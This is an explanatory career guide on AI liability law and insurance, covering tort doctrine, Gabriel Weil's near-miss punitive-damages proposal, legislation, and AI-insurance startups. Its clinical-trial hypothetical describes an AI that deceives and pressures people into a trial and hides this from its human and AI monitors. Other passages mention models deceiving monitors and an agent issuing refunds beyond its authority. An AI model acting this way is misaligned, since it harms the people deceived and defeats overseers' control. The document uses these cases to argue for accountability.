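# AI insurance and liability law as a career in AI safety

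## How liability and insurance work, and what the jobs are

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another. Insurance lets a party that might have to pay for such harm pay a regular premium instead of facing an uncertain bill. Both are centuries old, but in the past few years a small group of lawyers, economists and founders has tried to use them to make companies that build AI more careful.

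Advocates of AI liability and insurance argue that developers have too little incentive to prevent harm. A company that releases a powerful model early gains customers and investment, but if the model then helps someone attack a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the release. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that safety research costs one company money while its competitors share the benefit. A bad accident at one company would also turn the public against the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave prevention to the others. Liability should return some of this cost to the developer, and insurance should turn a distant, uncertain debt into a premium due this year, which would be higher for riskier companies. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that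 stands to benefit from the idea, though he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

### Who pays for harm

Tort liability is the duty, enforced by courts, to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Its two main forms are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care. In a case against an AI developer, that might mean showing that the developer skipped a test its peers would have run. Under strict liability, which already applies to commercial nuclear power, the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

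The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how firms behave, as well as how hard it is to win a lawsuit. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has no reason to do less of the risky activity. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to consider whether the product is worth releasing at all. Economists call how much of the risky activity a firm does its activity level, and distinguish this from how much care it takes.

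Courts can also award punitive damages, money beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to use them after near misses, so that developers pay for catastrophes that might have happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages because liability is easier to insure without them.

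All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party that can't pay in full, called judgment-proof, treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so the excess does not deter it.

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and a product with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $800,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But it would save the company only $500,000 a year, so under strict liability the company would turn it down.

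Negligence works better here, provided courts regard the safeguard as part of reasonable care. A company that installs it then escapes liability altogether, so it spends $800,000 to save the full $1 million. Shavell proved the general result that the judgment-proof problem exists under both rules but is milder under negligence. But if the safeguard costs $2 million, the company will refuse it under either rule, even though it would still prevent $5 million of expected harm. The technology is also so new that courts may not know which safeguards reasonable care includes.

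Insurance can close the gap. If an insurer covers the company in full and charges a premium equal to the expected claims, the premium is $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the company installs the safeguard at once.

This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, so the company gains nothing by paying for one, and in Shavell's model it takes less care than it would with no insurance at all. The company also has to want the policy, and it probably won't, because nine-tenths of that $10 million premium would cover losses that an uninsured company leaves with its victims. This is why there is interest in making insurance compulsory, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that such laws can also either increase or reduce care, depending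 on whether insurers can observe it.

The example leaves out reputation, which matters a lot when the people harmed are customers who can go elsewhere. For this reason, Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can add the most where accidents are catastrophic and harm people who aren't customers. But some of those accidents are uninsurable risks, too large for any insurer or court award to compensate for. Trout and colleagues use $50 billion in losses as a rule of thumb for the point where conventional private insurance becomes almost unavailable.

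### What an insurer does

Pooling is the oldest part of the insurance business. Flo and Rudolf, who explored founding an AI insurance company in 2024, explained it with flood policies. In their example, the insurer has no reserves and floods strike independently. Each policy costs £100 and carries a 10% chance of a £600 claim, so the insurer expects to pay out £60 and keep £40 on each policy.

With 10 policies, the insurer collects £1,000. It can pay one claim, but two would cost £1,200 and ruin it. The chance of two or more is about 26%. With 100 policies, it collects £10,000 and expects 10 claims. It can pay up to 16, which would cost £9,600, but a 17th would ruin it. The chance of 17 or more is about 2%. (Flo and Rudolf gave 0.2%, which is the chance of 20 or more.) The expected profit per policy is the same, but the larger insurer is much less likely to be ruined, so it can afford to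 charge less.

That calculation depends largely on losses being independent. If one storm flooded all 100 houses, the insurer would face a 10% chance of owing £60,000 with only £10,000 to pay it, and selling more policies would only increase the debt. AI appears to pose a similar problem. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model could bring claims from many policyholders in the same week.

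The insurer also has to decide whom to insure, at what price and on what conditions. This is called underwriting. Much of the skill lies in managing moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. An insurer can make the customer pay the first part of each loss (a deductible) and charge careful customers less. It can also require particular precautions, monitor whether customers keep them up, and refuse a claim from one who broke the terms. For an AI product, the precautions might include an outside audit, and the monitoring might include regular red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The idea that these measures reduce harm overall is called regulation by insurance, and scholars disagree about how often they do.

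An insurer that doesn't want to cover a risk can write an exclusion, a clause that removes that kind of loss from the policy. Many business policies currently neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and it means they may owe money for losses they didn't factor into their premiums.

Several kinds of company share the work. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies, while the money to pay claims comes from another company, often a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Armilla AI, a Canadian firm that sells only AI liability cover, operates this way through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The arrangement appeals to startups because they need expertise and a willing partner, but not much capital of their own.

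Large companies can also use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already do, but he thinks captives are a poor check on risk because they aren't independent of their parent companies. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders, like the one US nuclear operators have. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor one another.

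### The jobs, and ways into them

**Legal research and teaching.** Researchers work out how existing law would treat new cases, such as a developer whose customer misuses its model, and then write articles or advise officials. Most of these jobs need legal training. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank with hubs in Washington and Cambridge, England, regularly recruits for them.

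LawAI's US summer fellowship runs for ten weeks from June 14, 2027, and applications close on January 29, 2027. It pays $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 to fellows who relocate to Washington. Candidates need some formal study of US law or comparable experience, but no background in AI, and students about to start law school can apply. The EU law fellowship runs from June 28 to September 3 and pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 to fellows who move to Cambridge. A third track, Legal Frontiers, may suit people without legal training. On its *Seasonal Fellowships* page, LawAI encourages computer scientists, economists, historians and others to apply for this track if they can explain how their research would shape the law.

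Longer positions pay more. LawAI's *(Senior) Research Scholar* (2026) advertisement offered $100,000 to $140,000 for research scholars and $125,000 to $175,000 for senior ones in its 2026 round of one-year positions, which has now closed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also lists LawAI vacancies on its job board. In June 2026, its *Institute for Law and AI* page showed three research roles at $100,000 to $154,000, though these may no longer be open.

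Becoming a law professor takes longer. LawAI created a two-year academic fellowship that pays $130,000 a year for people preparing for the US academic job market, and it listed liability for AI harms among the fellowship's topics. Successful candidates are likely to have strong law school results as well as a court clerkship, time in practice, published work or something similar. Applications for the first round closed on July 31, 2026.

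**Drafting bills.** Drafters have to decide whether a bill imposes negligence or strict liability, whether the developer or the business using the model pays, and how much insurance either must carry. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes this as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text". The work suits lawyers with experience in a legislature or government agency, and LawAI has offered higher pay to candidates with more than a decade of that experience. Good drafting doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. California's governor vetoed one that would have assigned liability for certain catastrophic harms more clearly to AI developers.

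**Litigation.** Litigators bring and defend the claims. They need a law degree, a licence to practise and usually some years in a firm before they run a case. Trout and colleagues counted 173 lawsuits over generative or other frontier AI, filed from 2023 to 2025, in a George Washington University database. The count includes copyright and defamation disputes, so it is a poor measure of safety cases. Ordinary injury suits can appeal to someone worried about catastrophe because early rulings will shape what "reasonable care" means for an AI company, and because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The drawback is that litigators have to wait until someone has been hurt.

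**Underwriting and actuarial work.** An underwriter assesses a customer and sets the terms. An actuary builds the statistical models used to set the price. Actuaries generally complete a mathematical degree and several years of professional exams, while underwriters learn more on the job. The startup insurer Corgi offered £50,000 to £80,000 plus possible equity for one ordinary underwriting post. It asked for experience across several kinds of insurance and progress towards a professional qualification.

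Insurers usually set prices by predicting next year's claims from past ones. AI models change too quickly for that, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on tests of how a system performs. An underwriter who can interpret model evaluations would have an unusual advantage.

**Standards and audits.** An insurer that demands precautions needs a written list of them and an auditor to check that they are followed. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Team Member, AIUC-1 Standard* listing, the person who maintains AIUC's standard for AI agents drafts quarterly updates, turns new risks into controls that an auditor can test, and analyses incidents. The board lists the job under information security. That is probably the most useful background, along with an ability to write precisely.

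AIUC also hires generalists. Its August advertisement, *Founder's Office* (2026), sought people with roughly one to five years of work experience, perhaps in consulting, finance, law or engineering, but gave no salary. Its *Deployment Strategist* job, also listed that month, offered $150,000 to $250,000 plus equity, well above the pay for most of the legal jobs.

**Risk modellers** estimate how much an insurer could lose, especially from many claims at once. Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz were both quantitative analysts at Bank of America before they moved into this work. Reti had a degree in bioengineering and had worked on credit risk, and Ambroz had measured the Higgs boson at CERN. An incubator at BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, helped them start Exona Lab, as they recount in BlueDot Impact's *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*. Their software finds and quantifies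 AI liability across an insurer's policies, and it won a competition run by the insurer Generali and the trade conference ITC Europe (*The Challenge*).

MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, offers a more academic version of this work. Trout has a project there on how the US government might insure AI disasters costing more than about $10 billion without simply subsidising AI companies. MATS's *Cristian Trout* page lists two requirements for the technical variant, which don't apply to the policy variant: graduate-level study or other experience in designing markets or forecasting methods, and experience in designing experiments.

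Trout's published record includes no law degree or insurance career. He earned a master's in philosophy, did independent research with a student AI safety group at Harvard, and held a winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which supported his work on insurance. AIUC then hired him. His career shows that a body of relevant research can substitute for the usual credentials, though one example is little evidence of how often it does.

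**Founding a company.** A founder has to find customers, persuade an insurer or reinsurer to provide capital, and hire people with the expertise the team lacks. No qualification is required, but connections in insurance help a great deal. AIUC's three founders included a former McKinsey insurance partner and an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). Flo and Rudolf had no background in insurance or law, and gave up after a month.

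## Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk

Ordinary liability law can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue, or for one that costs far more than the company owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes two changes to US law to get around this. Developers of advanced AI would pay for the harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. If a system caused a modest accident that could easily have been a disaster, its developer would also pay for the disaster it had risked.

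### Why negligence may not be enough

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP interview, Weil said that negligence by an AI developer would be hard, though not impossible, to prove. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a victim would struggle to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Courts also tend not to ask whether the defendant should have been doing the activity at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects the same in AI cases, where a court might ask whether a developer skipped a standard test, but not whether it should have built a different kind of system.

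US law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people do them carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds keeping a pet tiger. He thinks judges could put training and releasing unpredictable AI systems in the same category without changing the doctrine much, but he doesn't expect them to until someone persuades them the danger is real.

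Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees with much of this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper notes that courts usually apply the doctrine to people who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. Courts also hesitate to apply it to common activities, and powerful models are becoming common. A legislature could overcome both obstacles by statute. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence covers more than Weil allows. Pennsylvania's highest court has accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and a court could say the same about releasing a model. In the injury cases Ramakrishnan found, AI companies argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to prevent.

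So the gap in negligence law may be narrower than Weil suggests. But strict liability is the smaller part of his proposal, and it wouldn't deter the worst outcomes by itself.

### Charging for near misses

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay the victim's loss. These can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. They also do little to deter it from risking an accident that kills a million people, because the company would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owed. In almost every US state, damages for a death also exclude the value of the life to the person who died. Weil pointed out on the AXRP podcast that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that a court would go that far, but he wants states to change the rule.

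Weil's main solution is to award punitive damages after near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system monitoring it. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

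A simpler hypothetical case shows how large the awards might need to be. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court could ever collect it. For the developer to expect to pay that amount, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because it has only a 1% chance of happening.

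Weil gives the general formula in a blog post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages for one plaintiff = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the expected loss from all accidents small enough to compensate. In the example, which has a single plaintiff, N is $100 million, CP is $100 million and CT is $1 million (1% of $100 million). The result is $10 billion if EP and EA are equal.

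Weil's own examples imply much smaller awards. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages add up to $2 billion, the whole expected loss from the catastrophe, with no increase for the chance that the trial might have gone well. Weil also writes in the blog post that estimating CT mostly means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT in the illustrative case is $100 million, and the award falls from $10 billion to $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $1 million for a $100 million risk. Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the larger award achieves this. Anyone drafting a bill based on his formula would have to choose between the two readings of CT.

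EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how far preventing one harm also prevents another. If a precaution that halves the plaintiff's expected loss also halves the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average for all the smaller accidents the system might cause. Weil wants punitive damages only where precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Punitive damages would probably be small or zero if a chatbot gave a wrong drug dose because of a typing error in a database, but they would be large if a model deceived its monitors.

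This condition matters because developers might otherwise get rid of only the warning signs. Weil told AXRP that a company whose model misbehaves in a test may be tempted to retrain it cheaply to stop that particular behaviour without fixing the cause. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer in the illustrative case halves the chance of the smaller accident but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, each award doubles to $20 billion, so it still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages. But if it eliminates the smaller accidents, it pays no punitive damages.

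The proposal therefore depends on developers expecting near misses. These can be rare, and in principle none has to happen, because the threat of paying changes developers' behaviour. But an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might produce no near miss that anyone could sue over. Weil accepts that his proposal would do little about such a system.

Someone also has to estimate N. Weil would have expert witnesses use tests of the model's capabilities and behaviour to estimate what risk a reasonable developer would have seen when it released the model. The experts would disagree widely, but he argues that juries only need to be roughly right on average.

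### When the developer can't pay

Suppose the developer in the illustrative case has only $5 billion. The court awards $10.1 billion, including compensation, but the developer can pay at most $5 billion. Its expected cost is therefore $50 million, about half of what it should be.

The developer's incentives are worse than that figure suggests, because it would have a reason to prevent the smaller accident but no reason to prevent the catastrophe. A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe would reduce the award to $5.1 billion, which is still more than the developer has, so the safeguard would save it nothing. Halving the chance of the smaller accident would reduce its expected cost to $25 million, since it can't lose more than it has.

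Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with the minimum cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. If the developer needed $10.1 billion of cover and the insurer charged only for expected claims, the policy would cost $101 million, or $51 million with the safeguard. A developer that couldn't find affordable cover and didn't have enough capital of its own couldn't release the model. The requirement would also restrain companies whose leaders think the risk is negligible, because they would have to convince an insurer.

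In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) explains how insurance could work as models change. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk after a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, or the discovery of an unexpected capability. Regulators would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but wouldn't have to decide which models were safe.

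Insurers have limits too. Weil told AXRP that policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper had assumed that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion. In the illustrative case, a developer that made the smaller accident ten times rarer, without reducing the larger risk, would raise each award to $100 billion, far more than a private insurer is likely to cover. Some states, including California, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so lawmakers there would have to change that rule.

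By 2026 Weil had largely accepted the limit. He wrote that premiums probably wouldn't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt is judgment-proof too. Compulsory insurance would cover losses that private money can pay for. He argues that it would still reduce the larger risks, since both kinds of risk call for better security, containment and monitoring. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also matter in a much worse incident. One breach is some evidence for his argument, but it can't show how often the two kinds of risk go together.

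For larger losses, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes. Lawfare, a law and security publication, has published a detailed version of this idea, modelled on the associations that pay claims when a US insurer fails. Sharing the losses would give developers a reason to watch one another.

Catastrophe bonds could also raise some money. Investors put up a sum, earn a high return, and lose the sum if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimate in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, perhaps growing to $5 billion within years. That $5 billion would cover only half of the award in the illustrative case.

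### Objections

**Should liability be central?** Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of being sued. Weil replied that legislatures could set the rules in advance and that insurers would restrain reckless developers. He also argued that regulators have to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less evidence. Regulators can enforce known precautions, but a developer that must pay for whatever goes wrong also has a reason to look for new ones.

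That is a good argument for keeping liability alongside regulation. It is a weaker argument for making liability central, because Weil's proposal is weakest for catastrophes that come without warning, where waiting for an accident would do the most harm. Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that strict rules might be premature and tort law was the better approach. In his 2026 article, he says that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging and calls for independent experts or officials with legal power to check developers' work.

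**Strict liability could suppress useful products.** AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their models, so Ramakrishnan thinks that making them pay all the costs would cause them to hold back too much. For example, a developer liable for every overdose might train its model to refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of a medicine. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer handled those questions, and no government is likely to subsidise individual answers. His objection seems right for everyday uses, but it matters less for a capability such as designing a pathogen, where most people would want the developer to hold back.

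**Victims may already have insurance.** Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate cover that people already have. For example, people with health insurance already pay for cover against medical bills. If AI developers also had to insure against those bills, they would pass on the cost in their prices, and customers would pay twice. Customers would be worse off unless the extra safety was worth more than the extra premiums. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and US judges often follow the institute's work, so his view may carry unusual weight. His objection is strongest for common injuries. Few people have insurance that would protect them in a catastrophe, and Weil's punitive damages are meant to deter developers regardless of who receives the money.

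**US courts restrict punitive damages.** They generally require malice or recklessness, which is even harder to prove than negligence. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely be constitutional. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial and 100 to 1 in the illustrative case. *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is a helpful precedent, because the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly on the grounds that TXO's scheme could have done much more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith. Weil told AXRP that he didn't expect judges to make the change themselves and that it would probably need legislation.

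**Developers might avoid learning about risks.** A company that investigates a danger creates records that a plaintiff can use against it, possibly to win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI, because developers have most of the relevant expertise. He suggests higher damages for companies that failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts this would be enough. Compulsory insurance might help, since insurers would charge more for a system they couldn't assess.

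**Weil concedes that liability doesn't fund shared safety research.** Because competitors share the benefits of such research, he suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government funding. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure these risks and spend the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and those contributions would determine how much public money each project received.

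Weil also concedes that liability can't stop a race between AI developers. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI then took less care over safety to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting accident.

### What lawmakers have done

The main US laws on catastrophic AI risk require disclosure but mostly don't change who pays for the harm. California's SB 1047 came closest to addressing Weil's concerns. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and let the state's attorney general sue them. This standard was closer to negligence than to strict liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses.

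While California was deciding what to do next, Weil and Arnold (2025) told the state's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't create a new liability rule for catastrophes or require insurance.

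The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A separate directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, applies strict liability to defective software. It covers injuries and some damage to property and data, but includes nothing like Weil's charge for near misses.

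The US liability laws of 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with smaller harms. California law now stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own (AB 316) and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots (SB 243). In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under rules similar to those for defective products. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil wants Congress to add an insurance requirement to it. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

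Some lawmakers have tried to reduce liability. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's safety standards, but it failed in 2026. A Connecticut law passed that spring sets up a pilot in which certification helps companies in court without fully protecting them. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

### From climate law to AI liability

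Weil came to this work from climate policy. He has a law degree from Georgetown and a further degree in environmental law, and he worked for the White House Council on Environmental Quality and the Climate Leadership Council. He had followed the debate about AI risk for over a decade, but thought of the risk as a technical problem and couldn't see what a lawyer would do about it.

That changed in the summer of 2023, when Weil joined the PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship. He was the only lawyer among 15 to 20 participants, who were mostly from the social sciences and philosophy. A mentor from the AI institute Mila helped him with the technical side. He already taught tort law and had argued for carbon taxes, which also make companies pay for harm to others. Harm from AI is usually easier to trace to one company than harm from carbon emissions,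 so he turned to lawsuits instead of a tax. He drafted the paper within about six months.

Weil's route is a good model for academics who already have expertise that applies to AI, but it would be much harder for someone without a law degree or a teaching post. It is also slow, since he circulated the paper in 2024 and a law review is due to publish it in 2027, under the new title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

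Weil has influenced other scholars. Van der Merwe and his co-authors cited his paper, and Ramakrishnan's article names him and responds to his arguments. There is much less evidence that he has influenced legislation. He told AXRP in 2024 that he was talking to state legislators, many of whom were afraid of opposing the technology industry. His biography for a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) says he regularly consults with lawmakers but names no bill. None of the laws described above includes punitive damages for near misses or compulsory insurance for frontier developers.

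Weil doesn't expect quick success. He told AXRP that he wanted the idea ready for when politicians were prepared to act, and much of that work remains. Lawyers could argue for strict liability in ordinary injury cases now, before anyone has to rule on a near miss. Technical researchers could work out how to estimate N and the elasticities, and Weil has offered to help them look for funding. He has also offered to advise anyone who wants to propose strict liability as a ballot measure in California.

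## Two attempts to build an AI insurer

No law yet requires AI developers to carry the insurance Weil proposes, so anyone selling it has to find customers who will buy it voluntarily. Flo and Rudolf tried in 2024 but gave up after a month without selling a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 and had an insured customer by February 2026.

### Flo and Rudolf's plan to insure AI lawyers

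Flo and Rudolf thought that an insurer would have a financial reason to learn how AI goes wrong, and that its claims records would become a database of real harms. To test the idea, they talked to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers.

Flo and Rudolf decided early on that frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models, would be poor customers. Most are large enough to absorb their own losses, and they know far more about their models' risks than an insurer does. The two looked instead at startups that build products on those models, and settled on legal software.

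Lawyers already buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a professional's mistake harms a client. An existing policy will probably cover an AI tool's mistakes if a lawyer checks its work, but may not if nobody does. Flo and Rudolf wanted to sell cover for unchecked work, starting as an MGA, with a reinsurer paying the claims. They planned to expand later into fields such as medicine and finance. They expected cover for AI mistakes to eventually make up most of the professional indemnity market, which they estimated at $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

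AI lawyers had no claims history from which to set prices, so Flo and Rudolf planned to borrow the human one:

1. Check the customer's basic precautions. For example, can the AI see one client's files while working for another, and does the product switch to a new model without testing it?
2. Collect legal documents written by the AI and comparable ones written by people.
3. Pay legal experts to count the mistakes in each set that could lead to a claim.
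4. Multiply the AI's error rate by a safety margin, because experts have more practice at spotting human mistakes and the AI may fail in ways nobody has thought of.
5. If the adjusted rate is still below the human rate, charge what the same firm would pay to insure its human lawyers. If it's higher, charge much more, probably for less cover, or refuse.

Suppose the experts find serious mistakes in 2% of the human documents and 1% of the AI documents, and the margin is 1.5. The adjusted AI rate is 1.5%, so the customer pays the human price. If the experts instead find serious mistakes in 1.6% of the AI documents, the adjusted rate is 2.4% and the customer pays extra.

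This method doesn't require predicting what a lawsuit would cost. Flo and Rudolf thought the size of a loss depended almost entirely on the case rather than on the AI, including what work the client had ordered and even the judge's mood.

It would still have been expensive to do well. If experts found 10 mistakes in 1,000 AI documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. After the margin, that becomes 0.7% to 2.7%, which could be well below or well above the human rate. At half an hour per document and $100 an hour, this inconclusive review would cost $50,000, not counting the cost of reviewing the human documents.

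AI and human lawyers also make different mistakes. Flo and Rudolf estimated that about half of claims against lawyers come from errors of legal substance, such as filing a motion in the wrong court. Another 30% come from administrative errors such as missed deadlines, and the rest from poor client relations or deliberate wrongdoing. They expected AI to do better than human lawyers in most of these categories, but not on legal substance. Two sets of documents with the same number of mistakes could therefore lead to quite different claims.

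### Why they stopped

Some customers did want the product. Several legal AI companies said they couldn't find a suitable policy and would have paid for one immediately. Orbital Witness, which makes software for property lawyers, had even designed its own with the insurer First Title. But at least one company wanted a policy mainly because a contract required it. Others didn't need one because a person checked the AI's work or because little was at stake. Many worried more about their reputation, which an insurance payment wouldn't repair.

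Finding a reinsurer was harder. None that Flo and Rudolf approached would work with them, and a new insurance startup normally needs 6 to 24 months to find one. They had decided to start the company only if they could see a way to do it in clearly less than six months. Neither had connections in an industry that relies heavily on them. Reinsurers also want to see past claims, and often take a new risk seriously only after a large loss.

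The six-month limit was partly a personal choice. Flo and Rudolf thought they could build something else useful in that time, and that AI might advance too fast for a slow-moving company to matter. They still believed a more patient team with better connections could succeed.

They considered asking frontier labs to supply the capital, perhaps through a shared pool, as in a mutual insurer. But the labs had more profitable uses for their money and wouldn't want to deal with insurance regulation. A shared pool might also make a lab's competitors look more trustworthy.

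Another option was to sell risk models to existing insurers. Insurers are slow to buy and generally want a long record of correct predictions. RMS, which models hurricanes and other natural catastrophes, started in the late 1980s, and Moody's bought it for $2 billion more than 30 years later, in 2021. Reti and Ambroz's Exona Lab has since tried a similar approach with AI liability.

### How AIUC turns tests into insurance

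AIUC's founders had more relevant experience. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was the first product hire at Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani led insurance work as a partner at McKinsey before becoming chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Brandon Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. They launched with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

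Friedman used to run GitHub, where customers had worried about the legal risks of its AI coding assistant. He had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million, but doesn't make clear whether that is a new round or the total.

The founders think companies will buy insurance without a law forcing them to. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to Microsoft's 2023 promise to cover customers' copyright losses from its AI tools. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises because customers had come to expect them. Smaller companies have bought insurance to make their own promises credible. If they need a policy to win large customers, the insurer can require safeguards before selling them one.

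AIUC lists its safeguards in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision). AIUC aims to update the standard quarterly, so there may be a newer release than the one from July 15, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counted 51 requirements in August 2026. They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

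For example, a customer service agent might issue a refund it has no authority to give. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, explains how the standard would deal with this. The company would show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions, and records its actions. The company could also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent break these rules.

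An outside auditor checks the company's controls once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor to get AIUC's accreditation, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers certification on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), the results also affect whether a company can get insurance and what it pays.

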